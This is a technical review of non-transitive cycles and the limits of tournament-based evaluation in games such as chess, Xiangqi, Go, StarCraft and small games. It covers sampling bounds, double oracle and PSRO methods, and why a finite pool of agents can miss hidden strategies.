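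All nine games showed the expected shape, with the largest clusters in the middle. The researchers then ran the training method described above on the tables of results. They started with a pool of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the pool on average. Small pools kept cycling. Above a certain size, which depended on the game, the pools reached the strongest agents in almost every experiment.

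Games designed for study behaved differently. In the disc game, each agent is a point on a disc and beats every agent less than half a turn behind it, and cycling continued at every pool size. In Blotto, each player divides 10 units among 5 fields, and the score is fields won minus fields lost. Its clusters keep growing as strength increases, because relabelling the fields doesn't change the game, so a strong player must randomize over all the rearrangements of a good allocation. Kuhn poker, which has a three-card deck and 64 pure strategies, seems to resemble Blotto. These exceptions suggest that the narrow upper end is typical of games in which players take turns and see the whole board, but perhaps not of games with hidden information or simultaneous moves.

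The evidence from the small games is weaker than it looks, because the choice of agents helps produce the shape. Of the 2,000 agents, 900 were trying to lose, and the researchers included them to find the lower part of the top. The upper part narrows partly for a similar reason. An agent that looks nine moves ahead in tic-tac-toe always sees the end of the game and never uses its random seed, so all 50 versions play identically and only one remains. Yet tic-tac-toe has many unbeatable strategies, since a player can open on any of the nine squares and still never lose. Also, agents that differ only in their seeds differ in their random moves, whereas the hypothesis is about styles of play.

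The paper's appendix contains a more serious problem for the hypothesis. The researchers generated a table of 1,000 imaginary agents from random numbers, with the result of agent i against agent j given by

f(i, j) = ½(W_ij − W_ji) + S_i − S_j

where S_i is the strength of agent i and the W terms are noise specific to the pairing. All of them come from normal distributions. This table also has the shape of a spinning top, because most agents have middling strength, and noise reverses results most easily between agents of similar strength. The shape can therefore appear without any styles of play, or indeed any game.

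The same researchers examined tic-tac-toe without sampling, by applying their theorem to strategies that look ahead a fixed number of moves. The guaranteed length of the longest cycle fell rapidly as the players looked further ahead. This fits the hypothesis and doesn't depend on which agents they chose. But it doesn't show that the cycles themselves get shorter, because a game can have a cycle where the theorem guarantees none, as rock-paper-scissors does.

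The StarCraft data are a table of results among 900 agents from the training league of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the table shows the geometry of that league, not necessarily of StarCraft itself. Because no agent in the league was trying to lose, they had reason to expect only the upper part of the spinning top. They attribute the lower part, which also appeared, to how the agents were trained. Later agents had learned to beat the early ones, which had never learned to defend themselves and so lost as reliably as agents trying to lose.

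Bertrand and colleagues analysed the same tables by another method. They took the logarithm of the odds for each pair of players and split the resulting matrix into a sum of disc games. The players in a disc game form one large cycle if their points surround the centre, and their results are transitive if the points all lie on one side of it. At most one disc game in the sum can be transitive. In the tables for Go and AlphaStar, the largest disc game was transitive, so strength explains more of the results in these pools than any cycle does. The smaller disc games may still contain cycles.

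A count of cycles in a sample also misses those with members outside it, which are most of them when the sample is small. Suppose the sample is a random fraction q of all relevant agents. It contains all three members of a three-agent cycle with probability q³, and exactly two with probability 3q²(1 − q). On average, there are therefore 3(1 − q)/q cycles with one member missing for each complete one. The two kinds are equally common when the sample contains three-quarters of the agents. If it contains 1,000 out of a million, there are about 3,000 cycles with one member missing for each complete one.

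A random sample of agents would at least give a fair estimate of the share of all trios that form cycles. But agents that differ in search depth and random seed are not a random sample of the agents people might build, and neither are 900 agents from one company's training run.

### Records of human play

Human players usually try to win, and they are not chosen by search depth. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2022) used more than a billion games from the chess websites Lichess and FICS. They grouped players into bins by rating, treated each bin as an agent and estimated how often players in one bin beat players in another. Both Nash clustering and the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles showed a spinning-top shape.

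*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong et al., 2023) applied the same approach to over 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, from the website PlayOK. The largest clusters were again at middling ratings. Cycles of three were most common among bins that won between 40 and 60 per cent of the time, and became rarer towards higher and lower win rates.

Both studies used Elo ratings to predict results for pairs of bins whose players never met. Predictions from ratings alone can't produce a cycle. Few players have extreme ratings, so these gaps are probably most common at both ends of the top, and filling them this way would make the ends look narrower than they are. Sanjaya and colleagues point out a related weakness, that Lichess uses a different rating system with a slightly different formula for predicting results. The formula printed in Li and colleagues' paper subtracts half the width of one bin from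 half the width of the other, which would turn every missing result into a tie if the bins have equal width. This is probably a misprint, and the formula should use the bins' midpoints.

Noise is a greater concern in the Xiangqi study than in the chess study, which has far more data and therefore more convincing results. Even with only 50 bins, 10,000 Xiangqi games would come to about four for each pair of bins and choice of who moves first. Neighbouring bins differ little in strength, so chance can easily reverse their results and create cycles. Bins in the middle have close neighbours both above and below, while those at either end have them on only one side, so chance alone would produce more cycles in the middle.

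It is also unclear what a cycle between rating bins means. A bin of players rated around 1,600 contains attackers, defenders and specialists in particular openings. If attackers beat specialists, specialists beat defenders, and defenders beat attackers, averaging over the bin hides most of that cycle. The method could therefore miss the cycles between styles that the hypothesis describes, and count accidental cycles between rating levels.

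Sanjaya and colleagues also simulated training with a pool of fixed size. They found that a fairly large pool was necessary, and that the minimum size depended on how cyclic the results were. They report that human players find it harder to improve at ratings where cycles are common. They suggest testing this properly by following individual players over time, which is difficult because chess websites don't usually provide rating histories.

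Bertrand and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about chess by looking at individual players. They analysed 4.7 million Lichess games from August 2019 to May 2020, each between a player rated at least 2,400 and one rated at least 2,200. To reduce noise, they kept only pairs who had played each other many times. When they required more than 80 games per pair, the largest component of the results was fully transitive. StarCraft results, drawn from 1.7 million tournament games, were less transitive than those in chess, even for pairs with more than 200 games.

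These players were far above average, so the chess result is compatible with a spinning top that is wide in the middle and narrow higher up. It also suggests that some of the cycles seen with fewer games per pair are noise. But the method used only the largest component, and a strict requirement on the number of games removes most pairings from the data. Three players can reveal a cycle only if all three pairs have met often enough. For StarCraft, the researchers also combined games regardless of which of the three races each player controlled, which could hide any cycles that arise because one race counters another.

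### Strong programs and language models

The evidence about strong programs consists mostly of individual examples. Klimenko and Klimenko found a cycle in a 2021 ranking of chess engines, in which Stockfish beat Fat Fritz, Fat Fritz beat Houdini, and Houdini beat Stockfish. These engines were ranked first, second and sixth, so the cycle lies near the top of the ranking, where the spinning-top hypothesis predicts few cycles. They list only who beat whom, without the margins or the number of games. They also note that the rules of chess allow, in principle, an algorithm that no other can beat, so cycles need not persist up to perfect play.

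Li and colleagues report a cycle among three versions of a Xiangqi program, which they call black, red and blue, saved at different times during self-play training. Black beat red with probability 0.62, and red beat blue with probability 0.54. They give the third result as red beating black with probability 0.63, which contradicts the first result. Blue would have to beat black to complete the cycle. Each pair played at least 100 games. If two equally strong players played 100 games without draws, a given player would have about a one in four chance of winning at least 54, so red's advantage over blue may be due to chance.

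In Go, researchers have found a clearer cycle, in which a superhuman program loses to an opponent that human amateurs can beat. That opponent isn't competent in the sense used here, because it loses to weak players, but unlike C, it doesn't lose on purpose.

The evidence from language models is the weakest so far, although they seem at first to form the most cycles. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Who is a Better Player*, had 20 models play chess, gomoku, Reversi, tic-tac-toe and a game whose rules the two players negotiated. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are much weaker than today's. Each pair played once per round-robin, and the researchers ran three round-robins for each game and averaged the number of cycles.

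| Game | Loops | Models in the largest loop |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 8 | 6 |
| Reversi | 79 | 17 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 79 | 19 |
| Gomoku | 93 | 17 |
| Negotiated rules | 93 | 19 |

Zhou and colleagues interpret the cycles as a sign that the models play inconsistently, which is more cautious than saying that the models counter one another's styles. Chance could account for all the cycles. If the 20 models were equally strong and every game had a winner, each trio would form a cycle with probability 1/4. A round-robin has 1,140 trios, so it would contain 285 cycles of three on average, plus any longer ones. Each pair also played only one game, so the model that moved first had an advantage that no return game offset.

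The figure for tic-tac-toe probably reflects mistakes. Perfect play never loses, but every member of a loop has lost to another member, so about 19 of the 20 models lost at least one game per round-robin. Distinguishing a real cycle from such accidents would take far more games. Each pair of models played three, whereas a win rate of 0.54 is two standard errors above one half only after about 600.

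## What can a finite tournament prove about the full game?

More matches make the entries of a payoff matrix more accurate, and a formula gives the number needed. But neither more matches nor any calculation on the matrix can correct for agents missing from the pool. Conclusions about the full game therefore need something more, such as an exact best response, a random sample of opponents or a known fact about the game's structure.

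Wellman and colleagues mention that a simulator may only approximate the real situation, which is another source of error. This matters for models of markets, but not when programs play actual chess or Go.

### How many matches are enough?

Suppose two agents play m independent matches, and the results lie in a range of width c. On the scale used here c is 1, because a loss counts as −0.5 and a win as +0.5. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, states that the measured average differs from the true one by more than ε with a probability of at most

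2 exp(−2mε²/c²)

A tournament produces many averages, and any of them could be wrong. The probability that at least one of N averages is off by more than ε is at most N times this expression. If the organiser accepts a risk of δ, solving for m gives the number of matches each pair should play:

m ≥ c² ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

*Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (Cousins, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) states the bound in this form. Ten agents make 45 pairs, and each pair needs only one estimate because one agent's average result is the negative of the other's. With ε and δ both equal to 0.05, m is ln(1,800)/0.005, or about 1,500 matches per pair and 67,500 in total. This gives at least a 95 per cent chance that all 45 estimates are within 0.05 of their true values.

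Halving ε to 0.025 raises the requirement to about 6,000 matches per pair. Enlarging the pool to 100 agents instead raises it only to about 2,440, because N appears inside a logarithm. But 100 agents make 4,950 pairs, so the total is about 12 million matches.

The bound doesn't require the results of different pairs to be independent. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* does assume independence, which would reduce the number of matches needed in the ten-agent tournament by about five per pair. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* calls this assumption needlessly strong, since all the results may depend on something shared, such as the weather in a simulated economy. The bound still holds if a poker tournament's organiser deals the same hands to every pair, as long as the hands are independent of one another.

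Hoeffding's inequality also allows for the largest variance that the range permits, and many tournaments have less. If v is the largest variance of any pair's results, Cousins and colleagues show that the following number of matches is enough:

2 ln(2N/δ) × (c/(3ε) + v/ε²)

Suppose that ten evenly matched chess programs draw 80 per cent of their games. The variance of a game's score is then 0.05, and about 400 matches per pair are enough, instead of the 1,500 that Hoeffding's bound requires. An organiser who has to estimate the variance from the same matches needs about 830. If there are no draws, the variance is 0.25 and this formula requires about 1,600 matches, slightly more than Hoeffding's bound.

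### What accurate results say about equilibria

Suppose every entry in the estimated matrix is within ε of the truth, and the organiser calculates an equilibrium from it. According to the estimates, no player gains by switching to another agent in the pool. But the true score after switching could be up to ε higher than estimated, and the true score before switching up to ε lower. Switching therefore gains at most 2ε, so the calculated equilibrium is a 2ε-equilibrium under the true scores. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* proves this for any number of players.

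In the ten-agent tournament, 2ε is 0.1. The guarantee is stronger if the game is symmetric and zero-sum and both players use the same mixture. Their true and estimated scores against each other are then both zero, which removes one of the two errors, so a player gains at most ε by switching.

The reverse also holds. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* shows that every exact equilibrium of the true matrix is a 2ε-equilibrium of the estimated one. A tiny change in the payoffs can create or remove an exact equilibrium, so an organiser who wants to be sure of finding the true equilibria has to look for approximate ones in the estimated matrix.

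*A Generalised Method* presents its result as one about the "true underlying game", which here is the restricted game, because the two games in the proof have the same strategies and differ only in their payoffs. In the invented example with A, B and D, infinitely many matches would establish that always playing A is an exact equilibrium among the three, but E would still beat A by 0.3.

### Why no calculation on the matrix can exclude a hidden cycle

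A payoff matrix for n agents places no limits on how a new agent could do against them, beyond the permitted range of −0.5 to 0.5. For any list of n numbers in that range, we can add a row containing the list, a column containing the same numbers with their signs reversed, and a zero where the two meet. The larger matrix is antisymmetric and all its entries are within the permitted range, so it is the payoff matrix of some symmetric zero-sum game.

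This makes it easy to turn a defeat into part of a cycle. If A beats D, a newcomer that beats A and loses to D completes the cycle. The table shows two possible newcomers to the pool of A, B and D.

| | Against A | Against B | Against D | Effect on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | D joins a cycle and nothing dominates it |
| F | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | D belongs to no cycle and A still dominates it |

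A calculation that uses only the results among A, B and D gives the same answer whether the missing agent is E or F, so it can't determine which. This applies to averages, ranks, gamescapes, Nash clusters and any method invented later, even when the results are perfectly accurate.

The Go data contain an example of this. *A Generalised Method* found no cycles among the AlphaGo versions, which became steadily stronger as DeepMind added components. The cycle described earlier involves two of those versions and Zen, another developer's program. Testing only the AlphaGo versions, however thoroughly, would not have revealed it.

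The argument doesn't prove that a suitable newcomer exists in a particular game. You can write down a row of wins against a perfect tic-tac-toe player, but the rules don't allow any strategy to achieve it. Only information from outside the matrix, such as these rules, can exclude a newcomer. Czarnecki and colleagues' theorem about communicative games doesn't prove that a newcomer exists either, because it constructs all the strategies in a table together rather than adding to an existing pool of agents.

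### The discovery gap

One such piece of information is the exact best response to a mixture. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, study methods that enlarge a pool by adding best responses, and they split exploitability into two parts:

full-game exploitability = exploitability within the pool + discovery gap

Exploitability within the pool is the most that pool agents can gain against the mixture. The discovery gap is how much more a best response from the full game can gain. It can't be negative, because the full game includes the pool. By definition, the two add up to the mixture's exploitability in the full game. Further calculation can remove only the exploitability within the pool.

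The table below applies it to three mixtures of A, B and D when the full game also contains E. The figures are for one player. *Virtual Double Oracle* adds both players' gains, which would double the figures if both players used the same mixture.

| Mixture | Exploitability within the pool | Discovery gap | Full-game exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A every time | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3/4 A, 1/4 D | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
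| 5/8 A, 3/8 D | 0.075 | 0 | 0.075 |

Playing A every time is the best of these mixtures within the pool but the worst in the full game. The last mixture has a discovery gap of zero even though E is missing from the pool, because A does just as well against that mixture as E does. So a gap of zero for one mixture doesn't show that the pool is complete. But if the mixture is also an equilibrium of the pool, both parts of its exploitability are zero, so it is an equilibrium of the full game too.

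Measuring the gap requires an exact best response to the mixture, chosen from all the strategies in the full game. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki could compute this because they used random matrices with at most 100 strategies per player and small card games such as Kuhn and Leduc poker. In Kuhn poker, their methods needed about 20 best-response queries before the full-game exploitability of the pool's equilibrium fell to about zero. In larger games, a trained opponent can replace the exact best response, but it gives only a lower bound on the gap. If it wins more against the mixture than any pool agent does, the gap is at least the difference, but the gap may be large even if it doesn't.

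More training within the pool doesn't close the discovery gap either. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki proved that, after T rounds of learning with a pool that has grown to k strategies, exploitability within the pool is at most a constant times √(k/T). The proof assumes exact payoffs and a limit on the initial weight of new strategies. The result gives no rate for the discovery gap.

### Which results carry over to the full game?

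Some conclusions from a tournament remain true whoever joins later:

- A cycle among agents in the pool is also a cycle in the full game, because a newcomer doesn't change the results between existing agents. With ten agents and 1,500 matches per pair, every cycle in which each measured margin exceeds 0.05 is real, with 95 per cent confidence for all such cycles together.
- If one agent beats another, the loser is beatable. In a symmetric zero-sum game, playing the loser every time is therefore not an equilibrium. It may still have a share in an equilibrium mixture, as rock does.
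- The best result that any pool agent achieves against an agent or mixture is a lower bound on its exploitability. New opponents can raise this bound but never lower it. If the results are estimates, the bound is smaller by ε.

Evidence against domination, such as E's results against A and D, also remains valid.

The lower bound on exploitability can be very loose, and looser for some agents than for others. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021) tested this in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, using poker games small enough to compute exact best responses. They pooled the strategies from several training runs, a common substitute when exact best responses can't be computed. Some mixtures that were highly exploitable in the full game looked quite safe against that pool.

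The combined pool also ranked the training methods incorrectly. Fictitious play, which trains each new agent against an even mixture of the earlier ones, seemed less exploitable than a rival method but was more exploitable in the full game. The researchers think this happens when one method finds a strategy that exploits the other's mixtures and the other finds no such strategy in return. Even a large pool may therefore make an agent look less exploitable than it is, because no opponent in the pool has learned to exploit its weaknesses.

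### Population exploitability

Population exploitability measures how safe a mixture the pool's agents could form if a player knew exactly which opponents to guard against. For a pool P in a symmetric zero-sum game, it is

min over mixtures x of P of ( max over strategies s in the full game of φ(s, x) )

where φ(s, x) is the average result of s against the mixture. The minimum covers only the pool, but the maximum covers the full game.

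Wang, Ma and Wellman use a closely related measure that Jordan and colleagues proposed in 2010, the regret of the minimum-regret constrained profile. A profile is a choice of mixture for each player, and a player's regret is the most that player could gain by switching to any strategy in the full game. The minimum-regret constrained profile has the smallest total regret of all profiles that use only pool strategies. In a two-player zero-sum game, the total regret is the sum of the two mixtures' exploitabilities, so each can be minimised separately. If the game is also symmetric, this minimum total is twice the population exploitability.

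Population exploitability cannot rise as the pool grows, because every mixture of the old agents is still available in the larger pool. Wang, Ma and Wellman also point out that it reaches zero exactly when the pool contains all the strategies used in some equilibrium of the full game.

The exploitability of the pool's own equilibrium is less well behaved, as the invented example shows when the full game consists of A, B, D and E.

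| Pool | Exploitability of the pool's equilibrium | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| B, D | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A, B, D | 0.3 | 0.075 |
| A, B, D, E | 0 | 0 |

Adding A to the pool of B and D makes a much safer mixture possible, but the pool's equilibrium becomes more exploitable because it now puts all its weight on A. Someone who measured only the equilibrium would conclude that adding A was a mistake.

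Wang, Ma and Wellman compared the two measures on restricted games sampled from Kuhn poker. In the five smallest, total regret averaged about 0.58 for the equilibria and about 0.32 for the best profiles the researchers found. Their search was approximate, so the true minimum may be lower.

They describe the search for the minimum as a non-convex problem, in which a method may get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. This is true of games in general, but in a two-player zero-sum game, exploitability is the maximum of several linear functions of the mixture, so any local minimum is also a global one. The main difficulty there is finding exact best responses in the full game. Population exploitability is therefore useful for comparing methods on small games, but no one can calculate it from a tournament's results.

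### When opponents are a random sample

A tournament can prove more if the tester draws opponents independently from a known distribution. Suppose a share q of the opponents in that distribution would beat the agent. The probability that it goes unbeaten in n pairings is then

(1 − q)ⁿ

If the agent is unbeaten in 50 pairings, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that q, the share of such opponents that would beat it, is at most about 5.8 per cent. Any q above 1 − 0.05^(1/50) would have made this outcome less than 5 per cent likely. Reducing the limit to 1 per cent takes 299 unbeaten pairings, and reducing it to 0.1 per cent takes 2,995.

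This assumes that the tester knows who is better in each pairing, which usually takes many matches. By Hoeffding's bound, about 1,520 matches per pairing would put all 50 results within 0.05 of their true values with 95 per cent confidence. Pairings closer than that would remain undecided. Either this statement or the earlier one could fail, so the confidence in both together would be only 90 per cent.

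One match against each opponent is enough to estimate the agent's average score. After matches against 50 random opponents, the measured average is within about 0.19 of the true value with 95 per cent confidence. But an agent with a good average can still lose heavily to a few opponents.

The agent must also be chosen before the test. If the tester tries 20 agents against 50 opponents each and reports on one that went unbeaten, that agent may have been lucky. Dividing the permitted 5 per cent risk among the 20 agents corrects for this and raises the limit from 5.8 to about 11.3 per cent. Someone who reports on the winner of a tournament faces the same problem.

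The most serious limitation is that the result applies only to opponents drawn at random from the same distribution as those in the tournament. It doesn't cover opponents trained to win, because training searches for the strategies that random sampling rarely finds. If one opponent in a million beats the agent, the agent would probably go unbeaten through thousands of random pairings, but a learning program that improves step by step might find that opponent quickly.

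Researchers seldom draw test opponents at random from all possible opponents. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* describes a common approach in evolutionary experiments, which is to test agents against "champions", typically the best opponents from independent runs. If 50 champions come from 50 independent runs of one method and none of them beats an agent chosen beforehand, the 5.8 per cent limit applies to champions from further runs of that method, but not to opponents from another method or from the same method with more training.

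### Assumptions about the structure of the game

Knowing something about the full game can also rule out some newcomers. Suppose the full game's payoff matrix has rank r, and the pool contains r agents whose rows are independent. Then any two agents' results against those r agents determine their result against each other. A newcomer's results against the r agents can still be chosen freely within the permitted range, but they determine its results against everyone else in the pool.

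The matrix for A, B and D has rank 2. One can reproduce it exactly by giving each agent a point in the plane and defining the result of an agent at (u, v) against one at (u′, v′) as uv′ − vu′. A is at (1, 0), B at (0.5, 0.2) and D at (0, 0.2). If the full game also had rank 2, E could not exist. An agent that beats A by 0.3 and loses to D by 0.3 would have to be at (−1.5, −0.3), so it would lose to B by 0.15, but E ties with B.

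But this new agent would still complete the cycle in which A beats D, D beats the new agent, and the new agent beats A. Low rank alone doesn't exclude a hidden cycle. A game of rank 2 has the same structure as the disc games of Bertrand and colleagues, so adding one agent on the other side of the origin can turn a transitive game into a cyclic one.

To exclude this, we would have to know the rank of the full matrix and that no agent can have a point on the other side, but we can't learn either from the pool. The rank of the pool's matrix is only a lower bound on the rank of the full matrix, as adding E showed.

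In a small game, listing every strategy reveals the structure. De Jong's *The challenge of accurate evaluation* gives the example of Nim, in which players take turns removing matches and whoever takes the last one wins. With one row of one match and another of three, there are 144 strategies. After removing those with identical results, six remain for the first player and nine for the second. Two numbers are enough to describe how any of the six performs against all nine. These numbers come from an ordering of the opponents, not from the rank of the matrix, but they serve the same purpose. However, once every opponent has been listed, there is no risk of missing one.

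The layered games described earlier give a stronger guarantee, because their cycles occur only within a layer. But this helps only if we know each agent's layer, and a hidden agent could reveal that two agents assigned to different layers belong to the same one.

Another useful assumption is closure under best responses, which means that for every mixture of pool agents, the pool contains at least one best response from the full game. Any equilibrium of the restricted game is then an equilibrium of the full game. If an outside strategy could gain against the equilibrium mixture, a best response in the pool would gain at least as much, which is impossible because no pool agent can gain against an equilibrium of the pool.

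Closure is a strong condition because there are infinitely many mixtures to check. Confirming a single equilibrium only requires checking the best response to it, as in the discovery-gap test. A closed pool can contain everything needed for optimal play and still be missing cycles. In the game of A, B, D and E, the pool of A, D and E is closed and has the same equilibrium as the full game, but the longer cycle that includes B would remain hidden.

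### Complete evaluation sets

De Jong and Pollack's (2004) complete evaluation sets reveal every distinction among n agents that any opponent could make, and need at most n² evaluators.

The main theorem concerns agents with several underlying skills. It assumes that one agent is better than another at some skill if and only if it scores higher against some possible evaluator. Under that assumption, one agent dominates another in results against a complete set of evaluators exactly when it dominates the other in the underlying skills. The tester doesn't need to know what the skills are, or even how many there are.

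The theorem guarantees only that such a set exists. To find it, de Jong and Pollack propose generating evaluators at random and keeping each one that reveals a new distinction. Every possible evaluator must have a non-zero probability of being generated. The search is certain to succeed only in the limit, and they give no bound on how long it takes. If the evaluators are strategies for a large game, the useful ones may be so rare that the search never reaches them in practice.

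It may also be impossible to recognise a complete set. Before E appears, nobody has seen an opponent against which D does better than A. Either no such opponent exists or the search hasn't found it yet. The results so far are the same in both cases, so the tester doesn't know whether to continue. Adding E removes the uncertainty, because the results then include all six possible distinctions among A, B and D. But if one agent dominates another in the full game, one distinction will always be missing, and the search alone can never confirm that the set is complete.

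In practice, de Jong and Pollack train evaluators to reveal distinctions among the current agents, and a new evaluator replaces its parent only if it makes every distinction the parent makes and at least one more. They tested the method on artificial games in which an agent is a list of numbers, each representing a skill. In one of these games, an evaluator tests an agent only on the evaluator's own highest number. The evaluators can easily cover only some of the skills, and the agents then stop improving at the rest. The method made steady progress on problems that the standard methods it was compared with couldn't handle. The researchers could tell that no skill had been neglected because these games have a known list of skills.

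Yo and de Jong (2019), in *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*, checked evaluation methods more directly by comparing four of them on the Majority Function problem, which concerns whether most of the bits in a string are ones. They chose a size at which they could test every solution on every possible case, which nobody can do for a game like Go. They then measured how closely the score from each method's selected tests correlated with the score from all the tests.

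## Can training against random mixtures of opponents find the missing strategies?

Balduzzi and colleagues suggested in 2019 that training against random mixtures of opponents would eventually find everything the pool has missed, but whether it would depends on which opponents the mixtures include. If they include only agents from the pool, training can never find some strategies, however long it continues. The search can find much more if the mixtures include every strategy in the game, but it may take far longer than anyone could wait.

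### The double oracle loop

The standard way to enlarge a pool is the double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003 for planning against an adversary. In a symmetric zero-sum game, both players can share one pool, and the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Play every pair of agents in the pool and fill in the payoff matrix.
2. Compute an equilibrium mixture from the matrix.
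3. Ask an oracle for a best response to that mixture from the full game.
4. If the response beats the mixture, add it to the pool and return to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

When the loop stops, no strategy in the full game beats the mixture, so the mixture is an equilibrium of the full game. The loop always stops in a finite game, because each earlier repetition adds a strategy that the pool lacked. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that each addition also enlarges the gamescape. A mixture of the pool's agents can at best tie with the pool's equilibrium, so an agent that beats the equilibrium can't be equivalent to such a mixture.

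Suppose the full game consists of A, B, D and E from the invented example, and the pool starts with only D. The best response to D is A, which joins the pool. The pool's equilibrium is then to play A every time. The best response to A is E, which joins next. Nothing beats the equilibrium of A, D and E, so the loop stops, having found the hidden cycle with two additions. B never joins, which does no harm because a mixture of A and D dominates it.

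PSRO generalises this loop. *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey of PSRO methods by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), lists three differences: the mixture in step 2 can follow any rule, the oracle can be approximate, and the payoffs are estimates from simulated matches.

### Drawing the mixture at random

The random version replaces the equilibrium in step 2 with a randomly drawn mixture of the pool. The weights for n agents are the lengths of the pieces of a stick broken at n − 1 random points. They follow a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to one, which is uniform over the possible mixtures. The stopping rule in step 4 no longer applies, because one mixture leading to nothing new is little evidence about the next.

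A random mixture differs from the even mixture that fictitious play uses, which is always the same for a given pool. Balduzzi and colleagues found that responses to the even mixture did about as well as responses to the equilibrium in two games about allocating resources. They didn't test random mixtures, but they warned that training against many mixtures would produce only weak or redundant agents.

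Random mixtures can be slower than the equilibrium. In the pool of A, B and D, the equilibrium is to play A every time, so the double oracle finds E at once. Now suppose we draw random weights a, b and d. Against this mixture, A scores 0.2(b + d) and E scores 0.3(a − d), so E is the best response if

a > 0.4 + 0.6d

E is the best response to 22.5 per cent of all mixtures, and A is the best response to the rest. Finding E therefore takes between four and five draws on average.

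### What randomness adds in the disc game

Random mixtures do better when the pool already contains an equilibrium of the full game, because the double oracle then has nothing left to respond to. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with the disc game, in which each agent is a point in a disc and the result of v against w is

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

This equals the product of the two agents' distances from the centre and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from v to w. A win is therefore largest when both agents are far from the centre and a quarter turn apart. In a disc of radius 1, the results range from −1 to 1, and halving them gives the scale used elsewhere.

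Three agents placed 0.5 from the centre, a third of a turn apart, form a cycle in which each beats the next by 0.5 × 0.5 × sin 120°, or about 0.217. A mixture of agents gets the same results as a single agent at their average position. The equal mixture is therefore equivalent to an agent at the centre, which ties with every agent in the disc. No response can beat it, so the double oracle stops.

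In almost every other mixture, the opponents' average position is away from the centre. The best response to such a mixture is an agent on the rim, a quarter turn clockwise from the average position, and its winning margin equals that position's distance from the centre.

| Weights of the three agents | Distance of the average position from the centre | Best result by a pool agent | Best result in the full game |
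|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.132 | 0.043 | 0.132 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.217 | 0.5 |

These payoffs come directly from the formula, because the 2019 paper's example contains a slip. The example places rock, paper and scissors at a distance of (√3/2)ε from the centre and gives each a winning margin of ε², but the formula gives about 0.65ε² at that distance. A distance of about 1.07ε would give the stated payoffs. The slip doesn't affect the argument.

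A random draw hits the exact centre with probability zero, so the first random mixture leads to an agent on the rim. Later mixtures lead to agents at other points on the rim, and the pool gradually covers almost the whole disc. No finite pool can cover it completely, because every point on the rim is a corner of the gamescape.

Training against random mixtures therefore does find the missing agents here in the long run, but they don't add any dimensions. The payoff matrix of the three original agents has rank 2, and so does that of the full game. The agents on the rim are stronger versions of strategies the pool already had. They don't make the pool safer, since its equilibrium already had an exploitability of zero. But they win by more against weak opponents, which Balduzzi and colleagues consider worth having. The researchers point out that if a game gained a move that always forces a tie,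 its equilibrium would become trivial to find, but its other strategies would be as interesting as before.

The benefit shrinks as the pool grows, because the random weights increasingly average out. If n agents are evenly spaced around the rim, the average position of a random mixture is typically about 1/√(n + 1) from the centre, which is 0.5 for three agents and 0.1 for a hundred. The best response wins by a margin equal to this distance, so the larger the pool, the less a learning program gains from finding it.

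### A cycle that random mixtures never find

Suppose players can play rock, paper or scissors with either hand. The usual rules apply if both use the same hand, and otherwise they tie. The game has six moves, which form two separate cycles.

If the pool starts with only left rock, the best response is left paper. Once both are in the pool, left scissors is the best response to any mixture in which rock has less than a third of the weight, so it joins after a few draws. The pool then contains all the left-hand moves, and every right-hand move scores zero against any mixture of them.

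A right-hand move can join the pool only if it is a best response, which requires that no left-hand move score above zero. But the scores of the three left-hand moves against such a mixture always add up to zero, so at least one is positive unless all three are zero. All three scores are zero only if the weights are exactly equal, which happens with probability zero. The best response is therefore almost certainly a left-hand move, however many mixtures we draw.

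The left-hand payoff matrix has rank 2 and the full matrix has rank 4, so the 2019 claim is false for mixtures of the pool, even with exact best responses and unlimited time.

The pool is still safe. The equal mixture of left-hand moves ties with all six moves, so it is an equilibrium of the full game and population exploitability is zero. But the pool has no way to profit from a weak opponent. Someone who always played right rock would lose every game to right paper, while the pool can only tie with them.

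If right rock is in the pool with the three left-hand moves, right paper is the best response to three-eighths of all mixtures, and right scissors can be added after right paper. The double oracle might still add neither, because the equal mixture of left-hand moves remains an equilibrium of the pool. Training against random mixtures can therefore complete the second cycle once any one of its moves is in the pool, but it can't find that first move.

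### Drawing opponents from the whole game

The 2019 paper's claim refers to distributions "over opponents" without specifying that the opponents must come from the pool. If we draw random weights for all six moves in the two-handed game, each move is the best response to one-sixth of the mixtures. After 30 draws, the chance that at least one move is still missing is below 3 per cent.

But even this search can miss a strategy in the game of A, B, D and E. An even mixture of A and D does better than B against every mixture that gives any weight to A, and a random mixture of all four almost certainly gives A some weight. B is therefore never the best response to such a mixture. The matrix for A, D and E has rank 2, and adding B raises it to 4. A search that started without B and kept only best responses would therefore miss two of the game's four dimensions, even if it drew its opponents from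 the whole game.

We can fix this by keeping the opponents as well as the responses to them. If we draw single strategies at random from a finite game and keep every one, we eventually have them all. The claim is then true, but the training contributes nothing, because we are just slowly listing the game's strategies.

Finding all of N equally likely strategies takes about N(ln N + 0.58) random draws, because most of the later draws repeat earlier ones. If a strategy is a string of 20 binary digits, N is about a million and the search takes about 15 million draws. Even tic-tac-toe has far too many strategies to find them all this way.

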